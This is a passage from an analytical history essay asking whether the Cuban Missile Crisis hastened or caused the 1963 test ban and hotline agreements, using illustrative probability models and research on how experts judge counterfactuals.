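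The crisis may have made the treaty more secure in the same way, by adding fear of war to slower pressures such as the Soviet quarrel with China. But Touborg measures security from the moment the supposed cause begins, and in mid-October 1962 a few different orders could have led to war and no treaty. If the governments would have signed a year or two later without the crisis, her test may imply that they got the treaty in spite of it. People who credit the crisis usually avoid this result by measuring from 28 October, when the worst danger was over.

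The crisis may also resemble the antidote case. It could have interrupted talks that were about to succeed that winter and also frightened Khrushchev into signing in July, in which case it would have both delayed and caused the treaty.

### The chance of agreement in each quarter

We can measure how much an accelerant matters by asking how likely the governments were to agree in any three-month period. If that chance is p, and it stays the same from one quarter to the next, then:

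chance of a treaty within n quarters = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the chance of a treaty is 8 percent a quarter without the crisis and 20 percent with it. Without the crisis, the chance of no treaty after eight quarters is 0.92 to the eighth power, or 51 percent, so the chance of a treaty is 49 percent. With the crisis, it is 83 percent. The last column of the table adds an illustrative 22 percent chance that the crisis ends in war and prevents any treaty.

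| Time allowed | Without the crisis (8 percent a quarter) | With the crisis (20 percent a quarter) | With the crisis, counting the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 59% | 46% |
| 2 years | 49% | 83% | 65% |
| 4 years | 74% | 97% | 76% |
| 10 years | 96% | Nearly 100% | 78% |

The rates are invented, but they are close to those implied by the rough estimates for the end of 1963. Over five quarters, a 31 percent chance of a treaty without the crisis works out to about 7 percent a quarter, and a 62 percent chance with it works out to about 18 percent a quarter.

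The crisis makes the biggest difference to whether a ban is reached when the window is about seven quarters long. In a much shorter window, even the higher rate with the crisis often produces no ban. Over ten years, even the lower rate nearly always produces one, so the crisis changes little except the date. The average wait is twelve and a half quarters at the lower rate and five at the higher one, a difference of almost two years.

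Because the crisis could have led to war, it makes a treaty more likely only over short windows. Between the fourth and fifth years, a treaty becomes more likely without the crisis than with it. Risking a war to get an agreement sooner makes very little sense if the agreement isn't urgent.

The weakest assumption is that the rate stays constant, because the fear caused by a crisis fades. If the crisis raised the rate to 20 percent a quarter for only a year, the chance of a treaty within two years would be 71 percent instead of 83. Some obstacles also barely weaken with time. Governments took 33 years after 1963 to agree on a comprehensive ban. If the chance of agreement had been 8 percent a quarter throughout, a wait that long would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of happening. Waiting helps only if the obstacle can change, as Khrushchev's demand for an underground moratorium did.

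### When did the window close?

On 14 June 1963 Secretary of State Rusk told colleagues that Kennedy saw Harriman's mission to Moscow as a "last chance" for an understanding with the Soviets, according to a record that Burr and Montford published. Kennedy may have said this to hurry his officials, but several later events could have proved him right.

After Kennedy's death in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson kept Rusk and most of Kennedy's other senior advisers, so the change of president alone would not necessarily have ended the talks. A Senate vote in 1964, an election year, would have been a bigger problem, because the Republican presidential candidate was Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the actual treaty in 1963.

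Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. His successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, might have kept asking for a moratorium on underground tests. But without the crisis Khrushchev might have lasted longer, because sending missiles to Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints against him.

**China's first test**, on 16 October 1964, is the most reliable deadline of the three, since the Chinese bomb programme did not depend on Cuba. Both governments had reasons to want a treaty in place before the test. During the Moscow talks, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the ban would be a way to "call [Beijing] to account" when it tested. In February 1963, American arms control officials worried about being trapped in a treaty while China ran a long series of tests. One idea was to delay the right of withdrawal for two or three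 years, so that France could finish testing before China really got started.

China carried out its first nuclear test in October 1964, so a treaty signed after that could not have pressured it to refrain. American generals would also have had a new argument for keeping the option to test. But a fifth nuclear power could have made Washington and Moscow more anxious to prevent a sixth.

The war in Vietnam would have made a test ban harder for Moscow to sign. In February 1965, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in reply to the attack on Pleiku while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. Sustained bombing began the next month, and Beijing could easily have criticized a Soviet leader who signed a treaty with Washington. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, while the war was at its height. Neither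 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up testing, but they are strong evidence that an agreement was still possible after 1964.

So the chance of a test ban probably fell after October 1964 without disappearing. Suppose the chance of a treaty in each quarter is 8 percent without the crisis and 20 percent with it until then, and 3 percent either way for the next four years. The total chance of a treaty is then 69 percent without the crisis and 90 percent with it. If the crisis never prevents a treaty that would otherwise have happened, it decides the outcome in about 21 cases out of 100 and changes at most the date in the other 69 that end in a treaty. Counting the 22 percent risk of war lowers the chance with the crisis from 90 to 70 percent, which is barely higher than the chance without it.

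### Policy windows

The best-known account in political science of why timing matters comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reached the agenda of the American federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon described three separate "streams": attention to a problem, work on possible solutions, and the political will to adopt one. Policy changes when all three come together during a short "window of opportunity", but most windows close before anyone uses them.

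Attention can shift within days, but a workable solution may take years, so people have to prepare solutions before anybody asks for them. They often scale back their ideas to make the drawbacks tolerable, as the West did in its three-environment draft of August 1962, which required no inspections. Kingdon also thought that a dramatic event rarely holds attention unless it reinforces a worry people already have. The Cuban crisis certainly did, because people already feared nuclear war.

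The dates fit less well. A summary of Kingdon's book on the Commons Library website lists the passing of a crisis among the things that close a policy window. The confrontation over Cuba had ended by late November 1962, eight months before the negotiators agreed. Perhaps the fear lasted that long, or perhaps a second window opened in the summer of 1963, when Soviet and Chinese delegations met and quarrelled in Moscow. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, suggested on 20 June that the prospects for a test ban depended on how those talks went. If he was right, the quarrel with China explains much of the timing.

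Kingdon's theory is also about how issues get onto an agenda, and the test ban had been on the agenda since the 1950s. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes how other scholars have extended the theory to decisions. Leaders win over people who could block a policy by offering concessions and package deals, much as Kennedy did with the Joint Chiefs. In autocracies, the ruler's approval matters most. The paper states the theory's main hypothesis as a claim that change "becomes more likely" when a window opens, the streams are ready and somebody pushes the idea. In the quarterly model, that means a higher rate for a while. The hypothesis does not specify how much higher or for how long, and those two numbers would settle whether the crisis changed more than the date.

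### Critical junctures

A second group of scholars studies "critical junctures". Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* defines these as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome, and distinguishes them from tipping points, where pressure builds steadily until it passes a threshold. If fallout and the quarrel with China were pushing Khrushchev toward a threshold, the crisis may only have helped him reach it sooner. If he was undecided that winter and the fright settled the matter, the crisis was closer to a critical juncture.

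Capoccia and Kelemen suggest judging how critical a juncture was by two things. The first is how much the juncture raised the probability of the outcome, and how close to certain the outcome then became. The second is how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself, measured on a logarithmic scale. They offer these as a way to think about rival histories and do not expect anyone to calculate scores.

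Their measure works poorly for an accelerant, which matters because it shortens the wait for an outcome. With the probabilities unchanged, the measure would rate the crisis as more critical the longer the treaty took to arrive. The crisis lasted 13 days and the treaty was signed 281 days after it ended, which gives a logarithm of about 3.1. If the governments had taken two years to sign, the logarithm would have been 4.0.

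The idea fits the Moscow talks of July 1963 better. In eleven days, the negotiators agreed to leave underground testing legal, and it stayed legal for decades.

### Did speed cost the comprehensive ban?

A treaty reached sooner may be weaker. The National Security Archive's *Current "Mini-Nukes" Debate Echoes Test Ban Failure 40 Years Ago* (2003) says the three governments "settled for" a limited treaty after failing to agree on a comprehensive one. Burr and Montford argue that the limited treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Until 1993, the United States also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

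In July 1963, though, there was no broader treaty to give up, because Khrushchev refused all inspections. American officials had considered a middle course, a limited ban with a yearly quota of underground tests. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, raised it on 20 June, and Kennedy's advisers discussed it again on 9 July. Ormsby-Gore doubted that Moscow would accept anything less than a comprehensive ban. By then Khrushchev had mentioned a partial ban to Spaak, but there is no sign that he would have accepted a quota.

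A better argument against the early treaty is that it reduced the pressure for a comprehensive ban just as inspections were becoming less necessary. In the summer of 1962 an American research programme called Vela found that the Soviet Union had fewer small tremors that could pass for explosions than Air Force analysts had estimated. The analysts' work was so secret that the mistake took years to come to light. As the estimates fell, Washington wanted fewer inspections. With a few more years of research, and a public still worried about fallout, the Americans might have come down to three inspections.

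But Khrushchev would still have had to accept those three. Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented an agreement in January 1963 even if the two sides had compromised on the number. Senior Soviet officials would not tolerate the openness that inspections required until years later.

We can estimate the possible loss with the quarterly model. Suppose a comprehensive ban had a 2 percent chance each quarter while fallout kept up the pressure, and a 0.5 percent chance once the limited treaty had relieved it. The chance of getting one within ten years would then fall from 55 percent to 18 percent, a large loss in exchange for an earlier treaty. Five years of failed talks do not rule out the 2 percent figure, since at that rate talks would fail for five years about two times in three. But the figure still looks optimistic given the Soviet attitude to inspectors.

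The earliest treaty on offer was also broader than the one the governments signed. An agreement by Kennedy's target date of January 1963 would probably have included some pause in underground testing. On Khrushchev's terms, though, the whole treaty might have ended when the pause did.

An earlier date was valuable in itself, because each further series of atmospheric tests would have spread more fallout. US government researchers tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. A two-year delay could have left time for another round of testing like that of 1961 and 1962.

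## Was the hotline a clearer product of the crisis than the test ban?

Yes. The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous, and the United States proposed such a link about six weeks after it ended. But both governments had proposed something similar before October 1962, so the crisis may have changed only the date of this agreement too.

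The hotline and the test ban are easy to compare because Kennedy and Khrushchev approved both after the crisis, and their representatives signed them 46 days apart. Better relations after Cuba could have helped with either. If the evidence that the crisis led to one agreement is much stronger than the evidence for the other, the reason is probably what each agreement did.

### Proposals before October 1962

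A direct link was proposed without success as early as 1958, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines*. In 1960 the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling warned in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident, a false alarm or mischief could start a war, and he became one of the link's main promoters. Another was the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who pressed both Kennedy and Richard Nixon about it during that year's presidential campaign, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*.

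By April 1961 American intelligence analysts were considering a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. The CIA's draft memorandum *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) describes how it might help. If the Americans saw ambiguous signs of a Soviet attack, the president could tell Khrushchev about them and explain that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. Each side could then go on alert instead of striking first.

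The analysts also saw problems. A leader planning a surprise attack would offer the same reassurances as one who was not. In a crisis, leaders often keep their intentions unclear on purpose, and a direct line would let one demand answers the other did not want to give. Still, the analysts thought Khrushchev "would probably favor the idea", especially for the prestige it would bring him.

Both governments then put the idea into their disarmament plans. On 18 April 1962 the United States submitted a treaty outline in Geneva that called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. On 16 July the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft treaty. But the official American history of the agreement, reprinted in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, notes that the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme.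 Washington could not have accepted them without also agreeing to general and complete disarmament, in which every country would give up its armed forces.

A week later, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he was making progress toward a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. He was not, and Kennedy (1962) replied in *The President's News Conference*, "I think the problem is not at the present time communications." He said the two governments understood each other but disagreed. He did worry about governments getting out of touch, and said he wanted to see the Soviet ambassador regularly for that reason. He apparently thought the existing channels were good enough.

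### What the crisis changed

Three months later those channels worked badly. The Americans took more than 12 hours to process one message of about 3,000 words from Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*. By then a second message had arrived. Miller writes that the Americans had contradictory letters and had to guess at Moscow's intentions. Time reported the following April that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. On 27 October Khrushchev broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow rather than wait for diplomats to deliver it (Simon and Simon 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*).

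A hotline would have solved only part of this problem. It would have cut the transmission time to minutes, but somebody would still have had to translate 3,000 words of Russian, and two contradictory letters would have been just as confusing if they had arrived sooner. Radio was already fast, but everyone could listen, which made it a poor way to discuss a concession.

On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Geneva conference a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures, including the link, which the United States was willing to adopt together or one at a time. This removed the difficulty of the previous July, because Moscow could now have the link without an agreement on anything else.

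Moscow took 16 weeks to accept the link. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963) lists two proposals that Soviet delegates made in the meantime: a promise not to station strategic nuclear delivery systems on foreign soil, and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the link on 5 April 1963.

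The evidence that the crisis changed Kennedy's mind is close to conclusive, because he answered nearly the same question differently before and after it. In July 1962 he said that communications were not the problem. In his American University speech of June 1963, which Miller quotes, he said that a direct link could help avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis.

Khrushchev's reasons are less clear. If the slow messages had alarmed him as much as they alarmed Kennedy, he might have accepted the link in December. He may have wanted the Geneva conference to have an achievement to report. According to an Associated Press report from 9 April, Papers Past's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*, the delegates had just drafted a report to the United Nations recording their total failure on a test ban, general disarmament and the smaller measures. Tsarapkin called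 the link the conference's only positive achievement. However, the final report, dated 10 April, lists the American paper of December without mentioning that Moscow had accepted part of it. If the Soviet government had wanted the acceptance mainly for that report, its delegate would probably have made sure the report mentioned it.

The two sides needed another eleven weeks to settle the details, and most of the resulting text is about equipment. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), the main telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government would write in its own language and supply the other with four sets of teleprinters to receive its messages. The United States paid for the section between Washington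 and London, the Soviet Union paid for the section between Moscow and Helsinki, and they split the cost of the rest.

The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders would have time to read a translation and think before replying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020). Kennedy also feared that a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war, according to Time. The agreement took effect the day it was signed, without a Senate vote, and the link began working on 30 August.

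### Comparing the two agreements

| | Hotline agreement | Three-environment ban |
|---|---|---|
| Did the crisis expose the problem it solved? | Yes, slow messages | No, the danger came from missiles in Cuba |
| How far had talks gone by October 1962? | Both sides had proposed a link, but only within larger plans | The West had offered a full draft, and the main dispute was over an underground moratorium |
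| What did each side give up? | The price of some circuits and machines | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| How could each side check compliance? | By sending a test message | With its own instruments |
| How did the crisis lead to a signature? | A separate offer in December, acceptance in April, signature in June | An offer of inspections in December, deadlock, then a treaty without inspections |

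The biggest difference is that the crisis exposed the problem the hotline was meant to solve. Anyone frightened by the slow communication that October had a reason to want a faster link in particular. A test ban would not have kept the missiles out of Cuba or made the confrontation easier to manage. Fear could lead to a test ban only indirectly, by making leaders want some agreement with the other side and then settle on one that was available.

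The talks before the crisis are harder to interpret. The two governments disagreed less about a hotline than about a test ban, so in one sense they were closer to a hotline agreement. But they had spent years negotiating over tests and were not negotiating separately over a hotline. After the crisis, the Americans took the hotline out of the disarmament plans and offered it by itself. The test ban didn't need this step because the West had already offered a separate draft treaty in August 1962.

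The hotline cost little money, but it risked straining both governments' alliances. The CIA's analysts had predicted in 1961 that it would make China more suspicious of Moscow, and that the leaders of France and West Germany would dislike it. In April 1963 the Americans were cool toward a British request to join the talks, because they expected France to demand the same privilege. Offending China probably mattered less to Khrushchev by then, since relations were already so bad, so the quarrel with China may have helped the hotline as well as the test ban. Even so, the hotline didn't require either government to give up any military activity, whereas the Joint Chiefs could list the weapons they would be unable to test under a three-environment ban.

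Verification helps explain why negotiators at Geneva agreed on the hotline but not on a comprehensive test ban. Once the link was working, the two sides tested it every day, so either would soon have known if the other had let it lapse. A comprehensive ban still depended on inspections. Three days after Tsarapkin accepted the link, the Czechoslovak delegate told the conference that the annual quota of inspections was the main issue, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963). The conference had spent all or part of 18 of its 25 full meetings between 12 February and 10 April on nuclear tests.

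But a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water took longer than the hotline because of the argument over underground tests, not because such a ban would have been hard to verify. In his December letter, Khrushchev agreed with Kennedy that each country's own instruments could detect such tests. On 17 July 1963, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, was still hoping for an agreement at least where nobody thought inspection on the ground necessary.

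Timing is weak evidence of which agreement was more a product of the crisis. The hotline agreement came 235 days after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and the test ban came after 281. The steps leading to each agreement are better evidence. Each step toward the hotline concerned the same proposal, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his December concession on the test ban before the treaty was signed.

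### Would the hotline have come anyway?

There is a good case that the crisis only hastened the hotline. Officials had studied the idea in 1961, both governments had included it in their plans in 1962, and it was cheap. Longer-range missiles were leaving leaders less time to clear up a false alarm, with or without Cuba. Taylor and Bean (2022) credit the Berlin crisis as well as the Cuban one with spurring work on a link in *Close Calls*. Another scare over Berlin, or a new American negotiator looking for a modest success, could have led Washington to offer the link on its own a year or two later.

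Later hotlines offer some support for this view. France set up a link with Moscow in 1966 and Britain agreed to one in 1967, both without a missile crisis of their own. However, they were copying an existing system, which is easier than persuading two rivals to build the first one.

The United States and China are a better comparison, and their history suggests the opposite. They did not set up a hotline between their leaders until 1998, 34 years after China's first nuclear test. They had no formal diplomatic relations for the first 15 of those years, which explains part of the delay but not the almost two decades that followed. Nuclear rivals can evidently go a long time without a cheap and useful link.

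The quarterly model used for the test ban shows how both sides of this argument could be partly right. Suppose that without the crisis there was a 5 percent chance of a hotline agreement in any quarter. The chance of going four years without one, roughly the period from 1958 to the crisis, would be 44 percent. The chance of an agreement in the next three quarters would be only 14 percent, but the chance within ten years would be 87 percent. On these invented numbers, the crisis was the main reason for an agreement as early as 1963, but one would probably have come by 1972 anyway. If the chance was only 1 percent a quarter, which the Chinese case makes believable, the ten-year chance is 33 percent, and the crisis probably determined whether there was a hotline that decade.

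So the hotline may not have depended on the crisis in the long run any more than the test ban did. It is the clearer product because we can follow how the crisis led to it. Since we normally count an event that hastens another as one of its causes, the crisis caused the hotline agreement even if a similar one would have followed later.

### A link that limits no weapons

The contrast suggests that a crisis most easily produces measures that repair a fault it has just exposed, require little of either side and leave their forces intact. The hotline was meant to keep a confrontation from turning into a war. It did not limit the weapons either government could build, test or deploy, and, as Taylor and Bean point out, the agreement did not even oblige them to use the link. The test ban restricted how they could test weapons, and to reach it the governments also relied on an existing draft, motives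 older than the crisis and a long argument over underground tests.

Two agreements cannot establish a general rule, and the test ban did follow the crisis, but it would be a mistake to count both as evidence that the crisis led to limits on arms. Miller calls the hotline the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, issued on the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". Those labels are fair if arms control includes anything that makes nuclear war less likely, but neither country gave up a weapon under the hotline agreement.

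A faster link can also carry threats. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to reassure Moscow that he wanted a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn that the two powers might clash if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. Johnson replied by ordering American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

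The hotline could still have helped bring about the test ban by showing both governments that they could reach agreement on something. In his announcement, Kennedy expressed the hope that "more encompassing measures" would follow. After the test ban was signed, the American delegate, Charles Stelle, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the two agreements were "initial breakthroughs". If the hotline made Khrushchev more willing to accept a limited ban, the crisis contributed to the treaty in a way that did not depend on lasting fear. The dates fit, since he accepted the hotline in April and publicly offered a limited ban on 2 July. But Stelle spoke after both agreements existed, and he described their order without saying that one had led to the other. A Soviet document from that spring that discussed the two together would be much better evidence.

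## Why do experts disagree about what might have been?

Experts disagree about what might have been partly because they judge it by their theories of politics. Experts whose theory explains what happened tend to deny that events could easily have gone another way. Imagining the alternatives in detail makes them less sure, but it can also lead them to overestimate the chances of many of those alternatives.

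The main evidence comes from *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001), which studied how professional observers of world politics reason about the past. One of its test cases was the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Why deny a near miss?

A covering law is a general rule that explains a particular event as an instance of that rule. An example is "nuclear powers avoid war with each other because each fears retaliation". Someone who accepts this rule is not surprised that the Cuban crisis ended peacefully.

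A close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have led to a very different outcome. One example is the claim that the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war if Kennedy had answered the loss of the U-2 over Cuba with air strikes. If that claim is true, the rule that nuclear powers don't go to war with each other held in 1962 only by luck.

Tetlock and Lebow compared experts' theoretical beliefs with their reactions to close calls of this kind. Experts were more likely to reject the close calls if they were strongly committed to a covering law or had a high need for closure, meaning that they preferred a settled explanation to continuing doubt.

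An expert can reject the air-strike story at several points. Kennedy might never have ordered the strike. If he had, Khrushchev might not have retaliated, or both leaders might have stopped the fighting within days. Any of these objections could be right, and someone with good evidence that deterrence works should doubt a story in which it fails.

The correlation also doesn't show which belief came first. An expert may call the crisis safe because he trusts deterrence, or he may have come to trust deterrence by studying the crisis and concluding that both leaders were careful.

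Experts who reject close calls only when they are inconvenient are harder to defend. Tetlock found this pattern in an earlier article, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998). In the first study, experts rejected close calls that undermined their preferred account of the past. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed welcomed close calls, because they could then say the predicted outcome had nearly happened. Both defences were more common among experts with a strong need for closure and simplicity.

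In one of Tetlock's examples, some experts had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power. After it fell, they were especially likely to say that the hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had almost succeeded. That claim is reasonable, because the coup might well have gone differently. But a forecaster who claims credit for a near miss should also admit when a correct forecast nearly turned out wrong.

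Non-experts also use close calls selectively. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened* reports two experiments in which 1,927 Americans judged how much Presidents Trump and Biden deserved blame for disasters that never occurred, such as a nuclear attack. Participants blamed a president more when told the disaster had nearly happened. The paper proposes that people are more likely to think about how close a disaster came when they oppose the leader.

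### Judging the crisis day by day

In the Cuban experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to work backwards through the crisis day by day, from 29 October 1962 to 16 October. By the 29th a peaceful ending was certain. For each earlier day, the experts judged how likely some peaceful ending had been, and how likely all the more violent endings combined had been.

Every possible ending was either peaceful or more violent, so the experts' probabilities for the two should add up to one on any given day. When the experts judged violent endings as a single group, the totals were only slightly above one.

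Other experts had to "unpack" the violent endings by dividing them into more specific ones. They considered whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean, how many people would have died and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons. The chances they gave to six kinds of violent ending added up to much more than the chance given by the experts who had judged war as a whole. With the chance of peace included, the totals were well above one.

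As an invented example, suppose an expert thinks that on 22 October peace had a 65 percent chance and war 38 percent, for a total of 103 percent. If asked about six kinds of war instead of war in general, the same expert might say 20, 12, 10, 6, 5 and 4 percent. None of these looks too high, but they add up to 57, which raises the total to 122. If we scale both sets of answers to total 100, the chance of peace is 63 percent in the first and 53 percent in the second, although the expert has learned nothing new about 1962.

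The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is from its description, and a detailed description brings to mind more reasons it could happen. An American destroyer forcing a Soviet submarine to the surface is easier to picture than "war", which makes it seem more likely.

A total of 122 shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The unpacked figures for war may be too high, or the expert may have been too confident about peace. Tetlock and Lebow see some value in the exercise, because many experts surprised themselves when they had to think through particular scenarios. But they warn that the more effort people put into exploring such scenarios, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them. They recommend asking both why the actual outcome happened and how it could have failed to happen, then adjusting the answers until they are consistent.

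They found a similar effect among historians judging whether the West's rise to world power was inevitable. Nobody seems to have repeated the Cuban experiment with a new group of experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

### Knowing how the story ended

Hindsight bias makes the first error, seeing the past as inevitable, more common. People who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported an experiment in which students estimated the chances of possible results before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to the results they believed had happened. Roese and Vohs (2012) review studies of the bias in accounting, sport, business and political strategy,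 and warn of its dangers in court, where juries must decide whether a harm was foreseeable.

In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) describe a related habit among historians that they call explanation bias. A historian finds a plausible path to an outcome and treats it as the probable one without seriously comparing it with others. Their examples include the 2008 financial crisis, which almost nobody predicted but many people easily explained afterwards.

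Another of their examples comes from the Cuban crisis. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy portrayed himself as an important voice for restraint in his brother's meetings. The historian Arthur Schlesinger supported that account in a 1978 biography because Kennedy's personal papers seemed to confirm it. Although the account was plausible and had documents behind it, the later release of the president's secret tapes showed that Robert Kennedy had exaggerated his role and misrepresented his position.

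### What would each school say about the test ban?

Tetlock and Lebow's findings suggest how people with different theories would be inclined to treat the test ban, though the two researchers did not ask their experts about it.

| Main belief | Likely account of the treaty | Near miss to reject | Near miss to welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence works | Both sides already feared war, and the treaty left their arsenals intact, so it needed no scare | One more incident at sea would have started a war | Without the missiles, the two leaders would have signed by January 1963 |
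| Leaders learn from danger | The scare taught Kennedy and Khrushchev to seek agreement | Khrushchev would have given way in 1963 because of China alone | Without the muddle over inspection numbers, they would have agreed on a comprehensive ban |
| Domestic politics decides | Kennedy signed what the Joint Chiefs and the Senate would accept | A bolder Kennedy could have settled for three inspections | The Chiefs could easily have turned against the treaty and sunk it |

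Deterrence theory can support the view that the crisis was irrelevant to the test ban, but some believers in deterrence would say that Kennedy's firmness over Cuba convinced Khrushchev to bargain, which would make the crisis decisive.

The view that leaders learn from danger is especially hard to test against this case, because it would attribute both the concession of December 1962 and the treaty of August 1963 to fear caused by the missile crisis. Experts who think domestic politics decides such outcomes have a different problem, because it was Soviet leaders who changed their minds, while the best evidence about domestic politics comes from the United States.

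Unpacking can mislead people about the test ban in either direction. Someone might list the ways a treaty could have come in 1963 without the crisis and give each a probability, as in this invented example. The leaders might have compromised on the underground moratorium during a visit in November (15 percent), or Khrushchev might have given up on a comprehensive ban in the spring (20 percent). China's approaching bomb might have hurried him (15 percent), a scare over Berlin might have replaced the one over Cuba (10 percent), or protests over fallout might have grown (10 percent). These probabilities add up to 70 percent.

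The treaty could also have failed in several ways. The moratorium dispute might have dragged on (25 percent), Berlin might have wrecked the talks (20 percent), or the Soviet Union might have begun new atmospheric tests (15 percent). The Chiefs (10 percent) or the Senate (5 percent) might have refused their consent. These chances add up to 75 percent. A historian would think a treaty likely after writing only the first list, and unlikely after writing only the second. The two lists together come to 145 percent, and scaling them to total 100 gives a treaty a 48 percent chance. But some of the routes overlap, so their chances should not have been added.

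An estimate like a three in ten chance of a treaty without the crisis comes from multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. This method has its own bias, since a pessimist can get a low number by splitting the story into more steps.

### Can specific evidence beat the bias?

*Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a reply to Tetlock's doubts, argues that we can still sometimes be fairly confident about a counterfactual if we have specific evidence and the event in question was rare. For example, if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would probably not have seized power by force that year. Another radical party could have tried it, but the reply's author has studied the period for decades without hearing of one that seriously considered it.

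Anyone who claims that something else would have produced the test ban should name the substitute and show that it existed before the crisis. The Soviet quarrel with China meets this standard, since it was getting worse before October 1962. Another scare over Berlin does not, because it would still have had to happen and then push Khrushchev toward a treaty, which the earlier Berlin crisis had failed to do.

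But a treaty was also a rare event. The nuclear powers had argued about testing for years without signing one, so we should hesitate to say that one was bound to come in any particular year.

### Running history again

The political scientist Ian Lustick proposes computer simulation as a different answer to Tetlock's pessimism. People struggle to learn from history because it happens only once and because they are biased. Lustick argues that simulation helps with both problems, because researchers can produce many alternative worlds under explicit rules and count how often each outcome occurs. He thinks Tetlock was wrong to dismiss the method as promising in theory but impractical.

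Researchers have since used simulations to test people's judgement. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS on questions of the form "how would history have been different if X had done Y?" Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, so the organisers could check their answers. *Does big data serve policy* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, had four simulated societies built with hidden causes and set teams of researchers to study them.

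*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, fight and develop technology. The forecasters, mostly AI models, receive a report on the game at turn 60. The researchers can then copy the saved game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 more gold, and play on to see what follows. In ordinary forecasts of quantities like treasuries and numbers of cities, the models' average error was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. That fits the advice to follow a counterfactual only a short way. Ten people who tried a small version did, on average, about as well as someone who spread their bets evenly across the possible outcomes.

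Lee and colleagues also suggest rerunning the same simulated world many times with different random numbers, which historians cannot do with 1963. Researchers could then compare a 70 percent forecast with how often the outcome occurred across the runs, rather than with a single result that might have been a fluke.

The Freeciv researchers acknowledge that skill at the game may not carry over to real politics, since the game has fixed rules and its players follow a program. A simulation of the test ban would have a more basic problem, because somebody would have to write a rule for how much fear of war affected Khrushchev's demand for a moratorium, and historians disagree about exactly that. Running the model ten thousand times would show what follows from the rule but not whether the rule is right. The simulation could still reveal which assumptions matter most, and building it would require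 each side to write its assumptions down.

### Writing the prediction down first

An easier remedy is for historians to predict explicitly what documents will show before they see them. In *Predicting the Past* (2025), Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, call for such predictions, which they name "retrodictions". A historian can publish them at the end of an article, or register them with reasons and confidence levels before visiting an archive. The paper also proposes tournaments in which organisers choose newly released documents and historians predict their contents.

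Historians already make such predictions without saying so. One concluded that in 1940 Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt had effectively settled the dispute over Britain's First World War debts. Later archival work showed that the debts went on causing tension for decades.

For the test ban, the cables of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, from May and June 1963 would make a good subject. Before reading them, a historian who doubts that fear changed Khrushchev's mind could write: "80 percent chance that Dobrynin reported an American offer of restraint in underground testing before 14 June." A common way to score this is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not:

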